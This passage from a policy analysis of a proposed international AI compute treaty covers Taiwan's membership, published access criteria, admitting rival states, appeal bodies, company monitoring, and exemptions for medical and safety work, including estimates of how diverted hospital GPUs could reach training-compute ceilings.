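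A US-led club could include Taiwan fairly easily, particularly if it worked through matching national laws, as CoCom did. Taiwan already has guest status in Pax Silica, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Taiwan's full participation would best secure the chip supply, but China would see it as a provocation, so it could also divide the blocs more than any other arrangement.

Under MIRI's draft, the difficulty would come once Taiwan was inside the treaty, because Beijing could use its veto over equipment sales to stop TSMC from replacing its lithography machines. Beijing would then gain power over Taiwan's most important industry without using force, which Taiwan and the United States would probably not accept. To avoid this, the Executive Council could approve replacement machines in advance, as long as the factories' total capacity did not grow and inspectors could check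 what they made.

### Remedies and their cost

Publishing the criteria for access would reduce the suspicion that members were rewarding their friends. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country in the middle tier could not tell what would have moved it up. Clear criteria would probably also strengthen the pressure to join. But the United States would have to give up discretion it has used freely in the Gulf.

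The treaty should also be open to rivals, or China will treat it as another alliance against it. Outsiders would still be under pressure, since each new supplier that joins leaves them fewer alternatives. But admitting rivals can weaken the rules. Russia helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, in 1996. Members gave up the power to veto one another's sales, but updates to the control lists still require consensus, and Russia has used that requirement to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies responded by adopting some new controls outside the arrangement. An AI treaty that admitted rivals would need to let a majority update its technical lists.

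A technical body could review refusals, so that a country denied chips would not have to appeal to the government that denied them. But the founders' vetoes over MIRI's technical body would make its independence doubtful in the cases where it matters most. Members would lose little leverage if the body only checked whether they had applied the published criteria, but they would lose more if sales had to go ahead while an appeal was pending.

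If the International AI Organization monitored companies on request, as Trager and colleagues suggest, poorer countries would benefit most. This would make joining easier without improving the position of countries that stay out. They also warn that states might try to use a monitoring organization to obtain secrets from frontier companies, but a country without such companies faces little of that risk.

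Exemptions for medicine weaken the pressure to join, because a government can stay out while its hospitals keep their AI, but they also make the embargo easier to defend. The UN Security Council accepted a similar trade-off in 2022, when it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions.

The danger is that someone diverts the hardware. Suppose members let a non-party's 100 largest hospitals buy eight H100s each. A government that collected all 800 could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, in about 15 days, but would need 40 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Members should therefore offer the hospitals medical AI over the internet from a monitored data centre if the ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but could ship the chips if it is 10<sup>27</sup>.

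An exemption for safety work could cover accident reports, methods for testing models and meetings between researchers. It would give an outsider almost no commercial benefit, so it would barely affect the decision to join. Some testing methods could help a developer build stronger models, so members would need to withhold those.

Treating compliant non-parties like members, as the Montreal Protocol does, removes the most pressure to choose a bloc, because a country that complies can keep its trade without signing. Members would still get the conduct they wanted, even without that country's signature.
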